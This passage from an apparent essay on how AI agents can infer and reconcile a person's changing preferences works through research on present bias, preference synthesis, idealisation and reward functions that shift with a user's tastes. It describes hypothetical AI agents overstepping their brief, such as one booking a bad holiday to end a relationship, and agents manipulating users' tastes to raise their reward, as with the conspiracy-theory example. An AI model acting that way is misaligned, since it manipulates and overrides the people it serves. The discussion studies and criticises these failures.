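The researchers then gave the program data on three meals eaten by one person, who had doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's longer route. The program gave a 59 percent probability that this person prefers the café. A version that did not allow for present bias inferred that the person prefers doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three meals to 50 people, 54 percent thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may well have been evenly split.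 The experiment shows that the program is about as unsure as people are, but it does not show that the program is right.

Other explanations fit the routes too. Beth might have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop on her route was closed. People who saw a single route and knew nothing else about the walker favoured explanations like this, or a simple preference for one shop, over temptation.

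The normative assumption here is that a person's real preferences are the ones she has before discounting for delay, and that the discounting is a mistake. In Ruth's case, this assumes that she is a single self with a bias rather than two competing selves. An agent that makes this assumption will protect her concert booking from her Friday impulses, and nothing in her behaviour could show the agent that it was wrong to do so.

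Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline. The student has underestimated how long the work takes. An agent that wrongly assumes present bias might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

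*Human irrationality* (2021) argues that people's biases can also help an agent infer their goals, if the agent knows about the biases. Suppose a concert nearly always sells out. A realistic Ruth stays at home whether she would like it a little or a lot, so her choice doesn't show which is true. An over-optimistic Ruth queues for a ticket only if she would like it a lot, so an agent that knows about her optimism can infer how much she would like the concert from whether she queues.

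### Learning the biases

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan their way around a grid. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged the chance of slipping, and some planned only a few steps ahead. Once the network had learned how a person plans, the researchers could search for the reward function that would make it produce that person's behaviour.

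To avoid the degenerate pairs, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, because someone who consistently pursues what she wants behaves exactly like someone with the opposite wants who consistently pursues what she hates. So they also assumed either that people plan close to optimally or that the agent already knows what people want in some of the tasks.

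In the experiments, learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Even when the researchers gave the system the true reward functions for some tasks, it did worse than an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person. They recommended a middle course that combines data with known biases. Better networks may have reduced the loss of accuracy since these 2019 experiments, but they won't have removed the need for the assumptions.

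Both of the further assumptions are doubtful for Ruth. She may be close to optimal when she shops for food, but she spends most evenings on something she doesn't enjoy. An agent that learned her planner from a task with an obvious purpose, such as driving home, might misread her evenings, because nothing on the road tempts her as the feed does. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people are likely to have different biases in different tasks.

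### Words, brains and other people's judgements

An agent could also rely on what Ruth says she wants. When she says she wants no cake in the house, the agent must assume that she knows what she wants and is telling the truth, and that what she says at the shop counts for more than what she does in the kitchen. Giving more weight to what she says at the shop is often reasonable, since she has more time to think there. But the choice blindness experiments showed that people can sincerely defend choices they never made and opinions they never held.

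Examining a person's reasoning might reveal a goal that can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand against Bob, who bets as if his were stronger. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, have judged from his confidence that he will win, and want to flatter him by losing. Either motive would lead her to call, but through different calculations. Someone who could read her thoughts as computer code would see whether she used the cards or Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose.

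This works only if the reader knows what each part of the code stands for, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. Berridge's rats kept liking sugar after they stopped seeking it, so a brain scan of Ruth might show one system that drives her to the feed and another that registers how little she enjoys it. The scan couldn't show which system an agent should serve. We would pick the system that registers enjoyment for the enjoyment goal, because that goal is defined by enjoyment, but someone who mainly wanted to win at chess might reasonably object.

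Another option is to rely on human judgement about what counts as a mistake, since people often agree. Most of Ruth's friends would call two joyless hours on the feed a lapse, but wouldn't say the same of a love of opera if she acquired one. Evans and colleagues tested their program against human judgement in this way, though they wanted later work to find a different standard. This approach assumes that shared judgements are correct, and people don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's choices between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An agent that relied on the majority view might also treat an unusual taste as an error, and try to correct someone who really does prefer to spend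 an evening on insurance forms.

### A platform that wants to help

Ruth's feed is already based on an inference about what people want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what happens when a platform sincerely tries to make its users happy but judges their happiness by how long they stay. They compare this platform to a host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it, while the guest hopes he will take the bowl away.

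Their model divides a user in two. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. *System 2* thinks ahead and decides whether to visit at all. If an item hooks system 1, which happens with probability p, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise system 2 decides. After each item, system 2 is still interested with probability q. While it is interested, an average item is worth v to it, and each item takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. Once it has lost interest, it gains nothing and still loses W for every further item. The two quantities that matter are the following:

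Average benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Average items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, system 2 decides against visiting, so the visit's length and benefit are both zero. The parameter p measures what Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*, the urge to have one more, as with chips. A higher p lengthens the visit but reduces its benefit. A higher q also lengthens the visit, but it increases the benefit because it keeps system 2 interested. Suppose an item is worth 1.5 to Ruth's system 2 and her time is worth 1.

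| Content of the feed | Items per visit | Benefit to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Not moreish (p = 0, q = 0.8) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Somewhat moreish (p = 0.5, q = 0.8) | 6 | 1.5 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate (p ≈ 0.71, q = 0.8) | 7.5 | 0 |
| More interesting, not moreish (p = 0, q ≈ 0.87) | 7.5 | 3.75 |

A platform that sees only the length of Ruth's visits can't distinguish the last two rows. If it can vary only how moreish its content is, it will make it more moreish until the benefit to her reaches zero, because that is where her visits are longest. If it goes any further, she quits, and the platform loses one of its most engaged users without warning. In practice, moreish items may also be more enjoyable, so the best level of moreishness for Ruth isn't always zero.

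Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make the normative assumption that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones. Given that assumption, a platform can learn from other evidence. It can ask people how happy they are with a visit and check whether longer visits make them happier. It can compare how long they wanted to stay with how long they stayed. It can also insert a break, which gives system 2 a chance to take over, and see who leaves. But Kleinberg and colleagues note that the conclusions a designer draws from such changes depend on the designer's idea of what a break does, which the data alone can't provide.

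The model covers only part of the enjoyment goal. It doesn't represent how past viewing changes later enjoyment, so it can't describe a feed that gradually trains Ruth to love it. System 2 may also value something other than enjoyment, since the thoughtful part of a person might prefer a dull lecture to a pleasant film.

### Teaching the algorithm by refusing

Ruth could try to change what the algorithm infers by acting differently. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how far ahead Ruth would have to plan. In the paper's model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, system 1 decides for how long, and the algorithm is optimised for long engagement.

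Suppose recordings of concerts are worth 10 to Ruth and gossip clips are worth 8, but the gossip holds her attention for longer. Enough other people like gossip that the algorithm shows it by default. If she refuses a clip, she loses 8 now but gets concerts from then on. Let γ be how much the next item counts for her compared with the present one. Refusing pays off only if γ × 10 is more than 8, so γ must be above 0.8. In Shirali's measure, this means looking more than 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 items ahead. The general threshold, with r for the reward from each kind of item, is:

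r(concert) / (r(concert) − r(gossip))

If the gossip were worth 9, she would have to look more than 10 items ahead. Someone who looks less far ahead accepts every clip, and the algorithm keeps showing her more. Strong present bias therefore makes it hard for a person to correct an algorithm that misreads her because of that bias.

A button that lets her signal disinterest for a small loss of utility would make this easier. If pressing it lowers her utility by 1 and gossip holds her attention twice as long as concerts do, the threshold falls from 5 items to 3.5. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict how a real platform would behave. But the model raises a difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning. Once Ruth knows that an agent is learning from her choices,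 she may refuse a clip she would enjoy in order to teach it something. An agent that ignores this motive will conclude that she dislikes gossip.

### Inferring goals through conversation

An agent built on a language model can simply ask her. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) starts from evidence that such agents do this badly. It cites findings that models often settle on a confident guess early in a conversation and fail to recover from it (Laban and colleagues, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2025). It also cites findings that agents hold wrong or unstable ideas of their partners' goals (Khatua and colleagues, *CooperBench*, a 2026 test of coding agents).

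Their own method keeps a list of possible goals in plain English and revises it after each round of conversation. Someone might begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for twelve and later add "no dairy". The language model proposes new goals, removes unlikely ones and compares the remaining sets of goals in pairs to judge which better fits the conversation. Sets that win most of their comparisons guide what the agent does next. The method's theory extends assistance games, in which an agent serves a person while uncertain what she wants, to goals that nobody listed in advance and that change as people talk.

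Ma and colleagues tested the method on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. In each area, at least one version of the method matched or outperformed agents that worked from the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. Language models simulated the users and scored most of the results. On smaller samples, human raters ranked the methods much as the model did.

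A separate test shows that the difficulty lies in coming up with the right candidate goal. The researchers used 30 multiple-choice questions, with the correct answer standing in for the true goal. When the list of candidates included that answer, comparing pairs always found it, while asking the model directly succeeded 56 to 63 percent of the time. When the model had to produce the candidates itself, comparing pairs succeeded only 33 percent of the time, and no method did better than 37 percent. The models were small, and larger ones would probably think of better candidates. But a multiple-choice answer is easier to guess than a goal like Ruth's, which she might not mention unless someone asked her about a pill.

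Language models do supply the missing assumptions in one respect, because they learn from human writing, which is full of judgements about what people want and where they go wrong. A language model asked why Ruth wants no cake in the house would almost certainly suggest that cake tempts her, not that she hates it and perversely eats it. In practice, this removes the degenerate pairs without anyone writing a rule against them.

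Nobody has written down the rule the model follows when it infers a goal. Suppose Ruth tells the agent on Sunday that she wants to spend less time on the feed, and on Tuesday night she says, "Just put the feed on." A model might treat the second request as a lapse, a change of mind or a reasonable exception. Each reading rests on a normative assumption, and a different prompt or model might lead to a different one. Ma and colleagues' tests would have trouble detecting a bad assumption, because they use models to play the user and score the result, and models that learned from similar writing may share the assumption. Human raters can catch some of these errors, but they may share it too.

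Ruth can read the goals this method lists, which is a clear advantage over a reward function encoded in a neural network. An agent could list its normative assumptions in the same way, for example "When Ruth asks for the feed late at night, she usually regrets it", and let her correct them. She would probably catch some mistakes that the agent could never find by watching her. The agent would still have to decide what to do if she deleted that assumption at eleven at night and restored it the next morning.

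## Turning contradictory preferences into one goal

Even an agent that knew all of Ruth's preferences might not know what to do for her. Suppose she is now forty, with two children and a job at an insurance company. At eight on a Tuesday evening she wants to rest, she wants a promotion this year, and she wants more time with her children. She could go to bed early, write a report that would help her get the promotion, play cards with the children, or scroll through her feed. She knows what she wants, but she has only one evening, so an agent planning it has to turn three wishes into a single goal. Economists, alignment researchers and philosophers have proposed different ways of doing this, which would not all lead to the same plan for Ruth's evening.

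### Keeping what all her choices agree on

The most cautious procedure uses only the choices that never conflict. The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, count one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available:

x P* y if, in every situation that offers both x and y, she does not choose y

A situation here is a set of options together with an *ancillary condition*. An ancillary condition is a feature of the circumstances that affects the person's choice but that someone acting for them would treat as irrelevant, such as the time of asking, the default or the wording. Bernheim and Rangel suggest distinguishing conditions from features of the options by considering what would change if somebody else made the decision. A car's colour belongs to the option because it stays the same whoever picks the car, while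 "chosen at the last minute" belongs to the condition because it describes the person choosing. The test suits an AI agent well because the agent makes decisions on the person's behalf.

The rule can't produce a cycle. Ruth once preferred a phone call to a film, a film to the feed, and the feed to a phone call. Suppose she makes the call when all three are available. Then she never picks the film when she could call, or the feed when she could watch a film, so the rule ranks the call above the film and the film above the feed. She picks the feed over the call when those are the only two options, but the call when a film is also available, so the rule leaves that pair unranked and there is no cycle. This holds for anyone, because if the rule ranked x above y, y above z and z above x, a person who had to choose from all three could not choose any of them.

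The rule also never ranks x above y if Ruth has even once chosen y when she could have had x. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property ranks more pairs, because a rule that did would have to rank some option above one she had chosen instead of it.

This rule may rank very few of her options, as her Tuesday evenings show. When she plans her week on Monday morning, she picks the report. When she is tired that evening, she picks bed. When the children bring her the cards, she plays, and when her phone buzzes, she opens the feed. She chooses each of the four under some condition, so the rule can't rank any of them above another. It correctly excludes refiling last year's insurance forms, which she never chooses when she could do anything else, but that doesn't help an agent plan her evening.

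When a person puts a price on something, the rule gives a range. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who owned a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. If one person gave both answers, the rule would place the mug's value somewhere between the two. In a later essay, Bernheim recommends accepting this kind of ambiguity.

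Over long periods the range can become enormous. Suppose Ruth halves the value of anything later than this month and doesn't discount in any other way. Tonight's rest is worth 10 to her, and the promotion is ten months away. If she could bind herself tonight, she would give up the rest for any promotion worth more than 20. But the rule takes account of every way of arranging the decision, including one where each month brings a new temptation to settle for half as much at once. She would expect to give in next month, so she might as well give in now. Ten halvings can turn a very valuable promotion into one evening's rest:

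The promotion beats the rest only if (½)¹⁰ × promotion > 10, so only if promotion > 10,240

The rule ranks the rest above the promotion only if the promotion is worth less than 20. For values in between, it does not rank the two. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that with short time periods their rule may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

The rule could rank more options if a designer discarded some of Ruth's choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this, but they also show why it is contentious. Some people would trust Monday's choice of the report because Ruth made it at a distance from temptation. Others would trust Tuesday's choice of bed because they think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Her choices don't show who is right. Bernheim later proposed a narrower reason for discarding a choice: the person misunderstood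 what an option would lead to. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers bananas in it, when it actually contains pears. If Ruth writes reports because she thinks her manager reads them, and he doesn't, the agent can ignore those choices, but it still can't rank the early night against the cards.

The enjoyment goal does badly under this rule. If Ruth once accepts the pill when someone describes it as a treatment for boredom, the rule no longer ranks refusing it above taking it. Even if she refuses it under every description, she would gladly choose it after taking it, so the rule ranks refusal higher only if someone decides that those later choices don't count.

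### Weighing and adding

Bernheim and Rangel's rule in effect gives every choice a veto, whereas Stuart Armstrong would give each preference a weight. He and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's reward function, so he looks for preferences in people's mental models. He calls a comparison between situations that differ in only one respect a *partial preference*, such as "I would rather be asleep than at this desk". He acknowledges that treating these as Ruth's preferences is a normative assumption. The agent would work out how she would answer hypothetical questions, keeping them short because a long or leading question might create the preference it was meant to find. It would then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations, and add them up, weighted by strength.

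Suppose rest has a weight of 5 for Ruth this evening, and the promotion and the children have 4 each. The table shows how well four possible evenings satisfy each wish, scored out of 10. The last column uses different weights, explained below.

| Evening | Rest | Promotion | Children | Total with weights 5, 4, 4 | Total with weights 5, 2, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early night | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
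| Report | 0 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Cards all evening | 3 | 0 | 10 | 55 | 75 |
| Some cards, then bed, with the report at six in the morning | 5 | 5 | 6 | 69 | 71 |

With the first set of weights, the mixed evening scores highest. Armstrong expects addition to produce compromises like this because people's preferences are rarely in complete opposition. But it does so only if a short time spent on an activity gives more than a proportional share of its value, as a short game of cards does here. If half the time always gave half the value, a mixed evening would score between the unmixed ones, and the best unmixed evening would win. For preferences about what kind of person to be, Armstrong suggests another possible formula, which gives the most influence to whichever preference is least satisfied.

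Ruth's meta-preferences can change the weights. Suppose she suspects that she wants the promotion mainly because her brother got one, and she wishes she cared less about it and more about her children. If this lowers the promotion's weight to 2 and raises the children's to 6, an evening of cards wins. But a meta-preference doesn't automatically prevail, so a vague wish to be less ambitious needn't cancel a deep love of her work.

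The time of day also matters, because the procedure combines the preferences a person has at a given moment. Rest has a high weight at eight in the evening but might have almost none at eight in the morning. Armstrong considers averaging over a longer period, which would smooth out passing urges but also give the person's preferences more time to drift and other people more time to manipulate them.

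The procedure involves so many arbitrary decisions that it could produce many different goals for the same person. Armstrong thinks this may matter less than it seems. In *Very different, very adequate outcomes*, he imagines an AI that maximises a mixture of a person's pleasure and the satisfaction of her preferences. Different proportions would lead to very different futures, but he thinks none in a broad middle range would be a disaster. The extremes are risky because an AI that pursued only pleasure would make people happy but ignore what they chose, while one that pursued only preferences might leave them permanently miserable.

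This is plausible for Ruth's Tuesday, since neither the cards nor the mixed evening would do her any harm. The pill is a harder test. A concert gives her 7 units of pleasure, as before, and the feed after the pill gives her 9. Refusing the pill satisfies her preferences completely, which counts as 10, and taking it counts as 0. If q is the share of the objective that goes to pleasure, the totals are:

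Concert: 7q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 3q

Pill and feed: 9q

The concert wins as long as q is below five sixths. But if a stronger pill made the feed worth 30, the concert would win only if q were below about 0.3. So a mixture that is adequate for a weak agent can be disastrous in one that can produce much more pleasure. Armstrong's claim needs either a limit on how high the pleasure score can go or a rule that pleasure can't outweigh certain things.

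Armstrong expects almost everyone to answer "no!" when a machine tells them what they really prefer. He suggests involving people in building the synthesis, and also raises the possibility that an AI, if it were safe enough, might subtly manipulate their preferences towards it. In Ruth's case, such manipulation would undermine the whole exercise, because her wish to keep her tastes would be one item in a sum and the agent would be allowed to influence the weights she supplies.

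### Asking a better-informed Ruth

Armstrong's synthesis corrects factual errors but otherwise takes people as they are. If Ruth were selfish or bigoted, her synthesised goal would be too. Idealisation goes further and bases the goal on what an improved version of her would want.

The philosopher Peter Railton developed an influential form of this idea in the 1980s. On his account, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of him would want him to want in his actual situation. In one of his examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear liquids instead. The informed version can also want something for the actual person that it wouldn't want for itself. If Ruth were fully informed, she would have no use for a first-aid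 course, but she might well want her ordinary self to take one.

On Tuesday evening, this adviser might know that the manager has already promised the promotion to someone else, that Ruth's headaches come from lack of sleep, and that her elder child will lose interest in cards within a year. The adviser would tell Ruth to play a few rounds and be in bed by nine. Idealisation is most convincing here because Ruth would probably reach the same conclusion if someone told her the facts.

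In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a more ambitious version called *coherent extrapolated volition*. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He meant this for humanity as a whole, and the AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. For a single person, an agent could simulate Ruth's reflection many times and act on whatever all the simulated Ruths agree about. This would apply the agreement rule to simulated people instead of actual choices, and it might leave the agent just as little to act on.

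The simulated Ruths could disagree just because they thought about things in a different order. One might start by reading about child development, and another by reading biographies of people who rose to the top of their professions. Each would then judge the second subject by the values she took from the first, like the man whose view of living past a hundred depended on which philosopher he met first. In the 1990s the philosopher David Sobel raised a related problem. To compare a life of ambition with a life at home, the adviser would need to know from experience what each is like, but living one would change how the other felt. Wiping her memory between lives would prevent this, but she would need to remember both at once to compare them.

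The adviser may also stop caring about what Ruth cares about. Sobel suggested that the adviser might see the ordinary Ruth as we would see ourselves after a severe brain injury. Connie Rosati argued that anyone able to take in so much information would have a very different character, so it isn't obvious why Ruth should accept the adviser as an authority. Someone who remembered a thousand childhoods might find an evening of cards very dull. Railton's wording helps a little because the adviser has to say what she wants for Ruth rather than for herself, but it can't guarantee that she still understands why the card games matter to Ruth.

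Ruth might even approve every step of her reflection and still end up somewhere she would have hated at the start. Suppose she agrees to give one evening a month to work instead of her children. This makes her slightly more ambitious, so she approves another evening, and so on. After twenty steps, she hardly sees her children and doesn't mind, which would horrify the Ruth who took the first step.

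One reply is to show the first Ruth the end point and let her reject it. Yudkowsky discussed a final check like this, which he called a last judge, and Armstrong considers it a sensible precaution, especially where a mistake would do more harm than perfection would do good. But a veto can also block improvements. The man who grew up among bigots might have refused to become his tolerant future self. Another reply is to idealise less. Yudkowsky worried about distance, his term for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person who exists now. There is almost no distance if Ruth only learns that her manager has promised the job to someone else, but after ten thousand years of thought she might want something that the present Ruth couldn't recognise as her own wish.

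Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution, which works when people's preferences change because they learn something. But preferences also change through drift, or because people deliberately take up a new way of life or adapt to bad conditions. In these cases, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. If Ruth's ambition fades because she has worked for years in an office that never promotes women, an adviser can't determine from additional facts alone whether to follow her earlier or later preferences.

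For the enjoyment goal, what the agent idealises matters a great deal. Knowing more about concerts helps the agent find ones Ruth would enjoy. But a fully informed adviser would also know how delightful the feed is for someone who loves it, and might recommend the pill. The agent should therefore correct Ruth's beliefs about what she would enjoy, but still measure enjoyment by her current tastes.

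### No rational Ruth inside

All this assumes that better reasoning would eventually give Ruth a definite answer, which Infante and colleagues doubt. They criticise *preference purification*, a method in behavioural economics that treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists use the psychology of the shell to explain the errors, but they assume that the inner agent has consistent preferences without giving a psychological account of it.

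To test the assumption, Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe in a cafeteria, who picks cream cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but these facts may still not determine which is better for him, all things considered. If they don't, and he feels drawn to whichever is in front, he makes no error of reasoning by taking it, so his choices can depend on the display just as Joe's do.

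If a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference between cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily, and it would be strange to call that invention Joe's real preference. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who defends purification, accepts that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification differently, arguing that an account of it can avoid the inner agent by relying on structural rather than procedural rationality. Philosophers usually understand structural rationality as coherence among a person's attitudes. This defense may answer the charge of bad psychology, but it leaves open what an agent should do when several coherent rankings fit Ruth equally well.

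The criticism doesn't apply to every mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy identical electricity at a higher price have usually made an error, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. If Ruth is about to pay extra for the same summer camp, the agent can safely point this out. But the criticism does apply to her choices on Tuesday. In one study they describe, workers chose a free snack for the following week and were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. We can explain why the time of day affected them without knowing whether the apple or the chocolate bar was the right choice. Similarly, knowing why Ruth chooses the report in the morning and bed in the evening doesn't show that either choice is a mistake.

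Bernheim now favours Slovic's view that people construct preferences as they need them. He describes being worried about money, pleased by a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall sense of how well he is doing. Armstrong also says that he is constructing a utility function rather than discovering one. The criticism is therefore weaker against the agreement rule and the weighted sum than against any procedure meant to uncover what Ruth already wanted. But a constructed goal needs some justification other than that Ruth already had it.

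Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the agent to meet the standards of a good assistant instead. Such an assistant recognises that some choices are hard and doesn't pretend to know the best answer. It helps the person make an informed choice and leaves the decision to her. It puts her values ahead of a passing request and lets those values grow without manipulating them. The researchers point out that developers already do something like this when they ask raters whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or harmless, since the raters apply a standard rather than report what they want.

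On Tuesday a good assistant might tell Ruth that the report isn't due until Friday, offer to draft its tables, and mention that the children have been asking for her. It wouldn't calculate that the cards score 75, and it wouldn't slip her the pill even if she had never mentioned her tastes. The non-alteration clause is safer here than as one weight in a sum.

But the assistant can't be perfectly neutral. Just as something has to go at the front of the cafeteria counter, the assistant has to mention one evening first. If Ruth is like Joe, the order may decide what she does. The assistant could vary the order, or let her say on Sunday how to present her evenings. The second option gives Sunday's Ruth some authority over Tuesday's, but she knows about it and can take it back.

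### Siding with one part of a divided person

*The self-unalignment problem*, a post based mostly on alignment researcher Jan Kulveit's ideas, describes what can happen when designers leave all this implicit. It models a person as several parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a process that turns those goals into action. "Do what she wants" could then mean following the outcome of that process or serving the parts directly.

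An agent that acts on the outcome of a person's competing preferences may change those preferences. Suppose Ruth asks an agent to help her be more productive at work. Her friends, her children and her love of music compete for her attention, so the agent could succeed by making her care less about them. It would be doing what she asked, but also siding with the part of her that made the request against the parts that care about other things.

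An agent that serves the conflicting parts of a person may override the way that person reconciles them. In the post's example, a woman asks an AI to find a holiday for her and her partner. The AI simulates years of her private deliberation, concludes that she really wants to leave him, and books somewhere horrible so that they will quarrel. The AI may be right about where years of reflection would lead her. But she asked for a holiday, and the decision about her relationship was hers to make at her own pace.

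More computing power doesn't remove the difficulty. Even with unlimited time to bargain with one another, some of Ruth's parts may benefit more than others. The post cites a theorem by Andrew Critch about an AI that serves several parties with different beliefs. The AI's policy is efficient if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another, as each party judges by its own beliefs. An efficient policy must over time favour whichever party predicts events best. Suppose the ambitious part of Ruth understands offices very well, while the part that loves her children forecasts badly. The ambitious part would gradually gain influence, although being good at predictions has nothing to do with how much her children matter.

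According to the post, meta-preferences probably don't settle the matter. Ruth's wish to care less about the promotion is also one of her preferences, but other combinations of preferences and meta-preferences might be just as stable. The post also describes coherent extrapolated volition as aimed at the right problem but far from anything developers could write as a training objective. Letting simulated people deliberate for thousands of years would itself require an AI already aligned well enough not to interfere.

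An agent working for Ruth should therefore not aim at a single ranking of everything she might do. Where her choices are consistent and little is at stake, it should act without asking. When she is wrong about the facts, it should correct her. Where her wishes conflict and she has no settled way to trade them off, it should look for ways to spend the evening that reduce the conflict. For example, drafting the tables for her report helps her more than calculating how much the report is worth, because it leaves her time for the cards. If a conflict remains, the agent should leave the choice to her and avoid options that would permanently rule out the others.

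The enjoyment goal can guide such an agent without settling every conflict. Wanting enjoyable evenings gives Ruth a reason to play cards and a reason to sleep, but it may not help the agent decide what to do about the promotion, which she could want for reasons largely unrelated to enjoyment. The non-alteration clause should limit how the agent pursues all three wishes. Otherwise, the agent could easily end the conflict by making her stop wanting to see her children.

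## Writing an objective for people whose tastes can change

The usual model of an agent's task leaves no way to write a rule that protects Ruth's tastes. It has situations, actions and one fixed reward function, so within the model the agent can change anything in Ruth's life except what she enjoys.

Micah Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, her tastes θ can change along with her situation s. Whenever the agent takes an action a, the model gives a probability for each new situation s′ and each new set of tastes θ′:

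T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Every evening has a score under each set of tastes, including evenings when she would have different tastes. An evening on the feed after she has taken the pill still scores 2 under her present tastes.

In the paper's main example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories. With his natural tastes, Bob scores this at −100. Seeing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further dose at +100, but he returns to his natural tastes if the agent stops. An agent that adds up the scores as Bob gives them loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every later one. It breaks even after two steps and has collected 800 after ten, so it converts him. The original Bob would want the agent never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, but the converted Bob would want it to keep showing them.

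Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*: no policy is best by every taste the person could come to have. More data about Bob wouldn't help, because the model already contains all his scores. A designer could treat θ as part of the situation and use a single reward function, much as finer descriptions removed the cycle from Ruth's preferences, but would still have to decide how that function scores a contented conspiracy theorist.

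### Influence and the inactive agent

To say that an agent influenced Ruth's tastes, we need to know how they would have developed without it. The model therefore assumes an inactive policy, written π₀ here, under which the agent does nothing at every step. Her tastes could still take various courses, each with some probability. A policy π influences her tastes if it changes those probabilities:

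P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that is best under it influences the person's tastes. Unintended side effects count as influence, and so does preventing a change. For example, if Ruth would have come to love opera but doesn't because the agent keeps her away from it, the agent has influenced her tastes.

The definition depends on what counts as doing nothing. This is clear enough for an assistant that can stay silent, but a feed always has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the feed's default, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. A company could make its influence look small by choosing a default that already influences people heavily.

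### Eight objectives

Suppose an agent picks Ruth's music for ten days. Jazz gives her 5 units of enjoyment a day and pop gives her 3. The agent can also spend a day retraining her with a programme she doesn't enjoy at all, after which pop gives her 9 and jazz still gives her 5.

| Plan | Enjoyment as she lives it | Score by her initial tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Jazz every day | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
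| One day of retraining, then pop | 0 + 9 × 9 = 81 | 0 + 9 × 3 = 27 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which tastes they use to score what happens. In the next table, R(t; θ) is the score, under tastes θ, of what happens at step t, and Σ adds up the steps. Ruth's tastes are θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t, and θₑ at the end. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximises the average. The last column assumes that Ruth's tastes would stay the same without the agent.

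| Objective | What the agent maximises | What it does with Ruth's music |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ) | Retrains her |
| Final reward | Σ R(t; θₑ) | Retrains her |
| Initial reward | Σ R(t; θ₀) | Plays jazz |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(t; θₚ), where θₚ are the tastes a designer considers correct | Plays jazz or pop, depending on θₚ |
| Myopic reward | R(t; θₜ) at each step, ignoring later steps | Plays jazz |
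| Natural shifts reward | Σ R(t; θ), averaged over the tastes θ she might have at step t under π₀ | Plays jazz |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ), using only policies that don't influence her tastes | Plays jazz |
| ParetoUD | No single total; all her possible tastes must score the policy at least as high as π₀ | Leaves her music as it was |

*Real-time reward* scores each day by the tastes Ruth has that day, so it rewards the agent for changing her tastes. Retraining beats jazz if the agent plans at least three days ahead, because two days of improved pop are worth 18 and three days of jazz are worth 15. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two sets of tastes and an irreversible change from one to the other. An agent that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the average reward after it is higher than the best average without it. Recommender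 systems trained to maximize clicks over time come close to this objective, because people click according to their current tastes.

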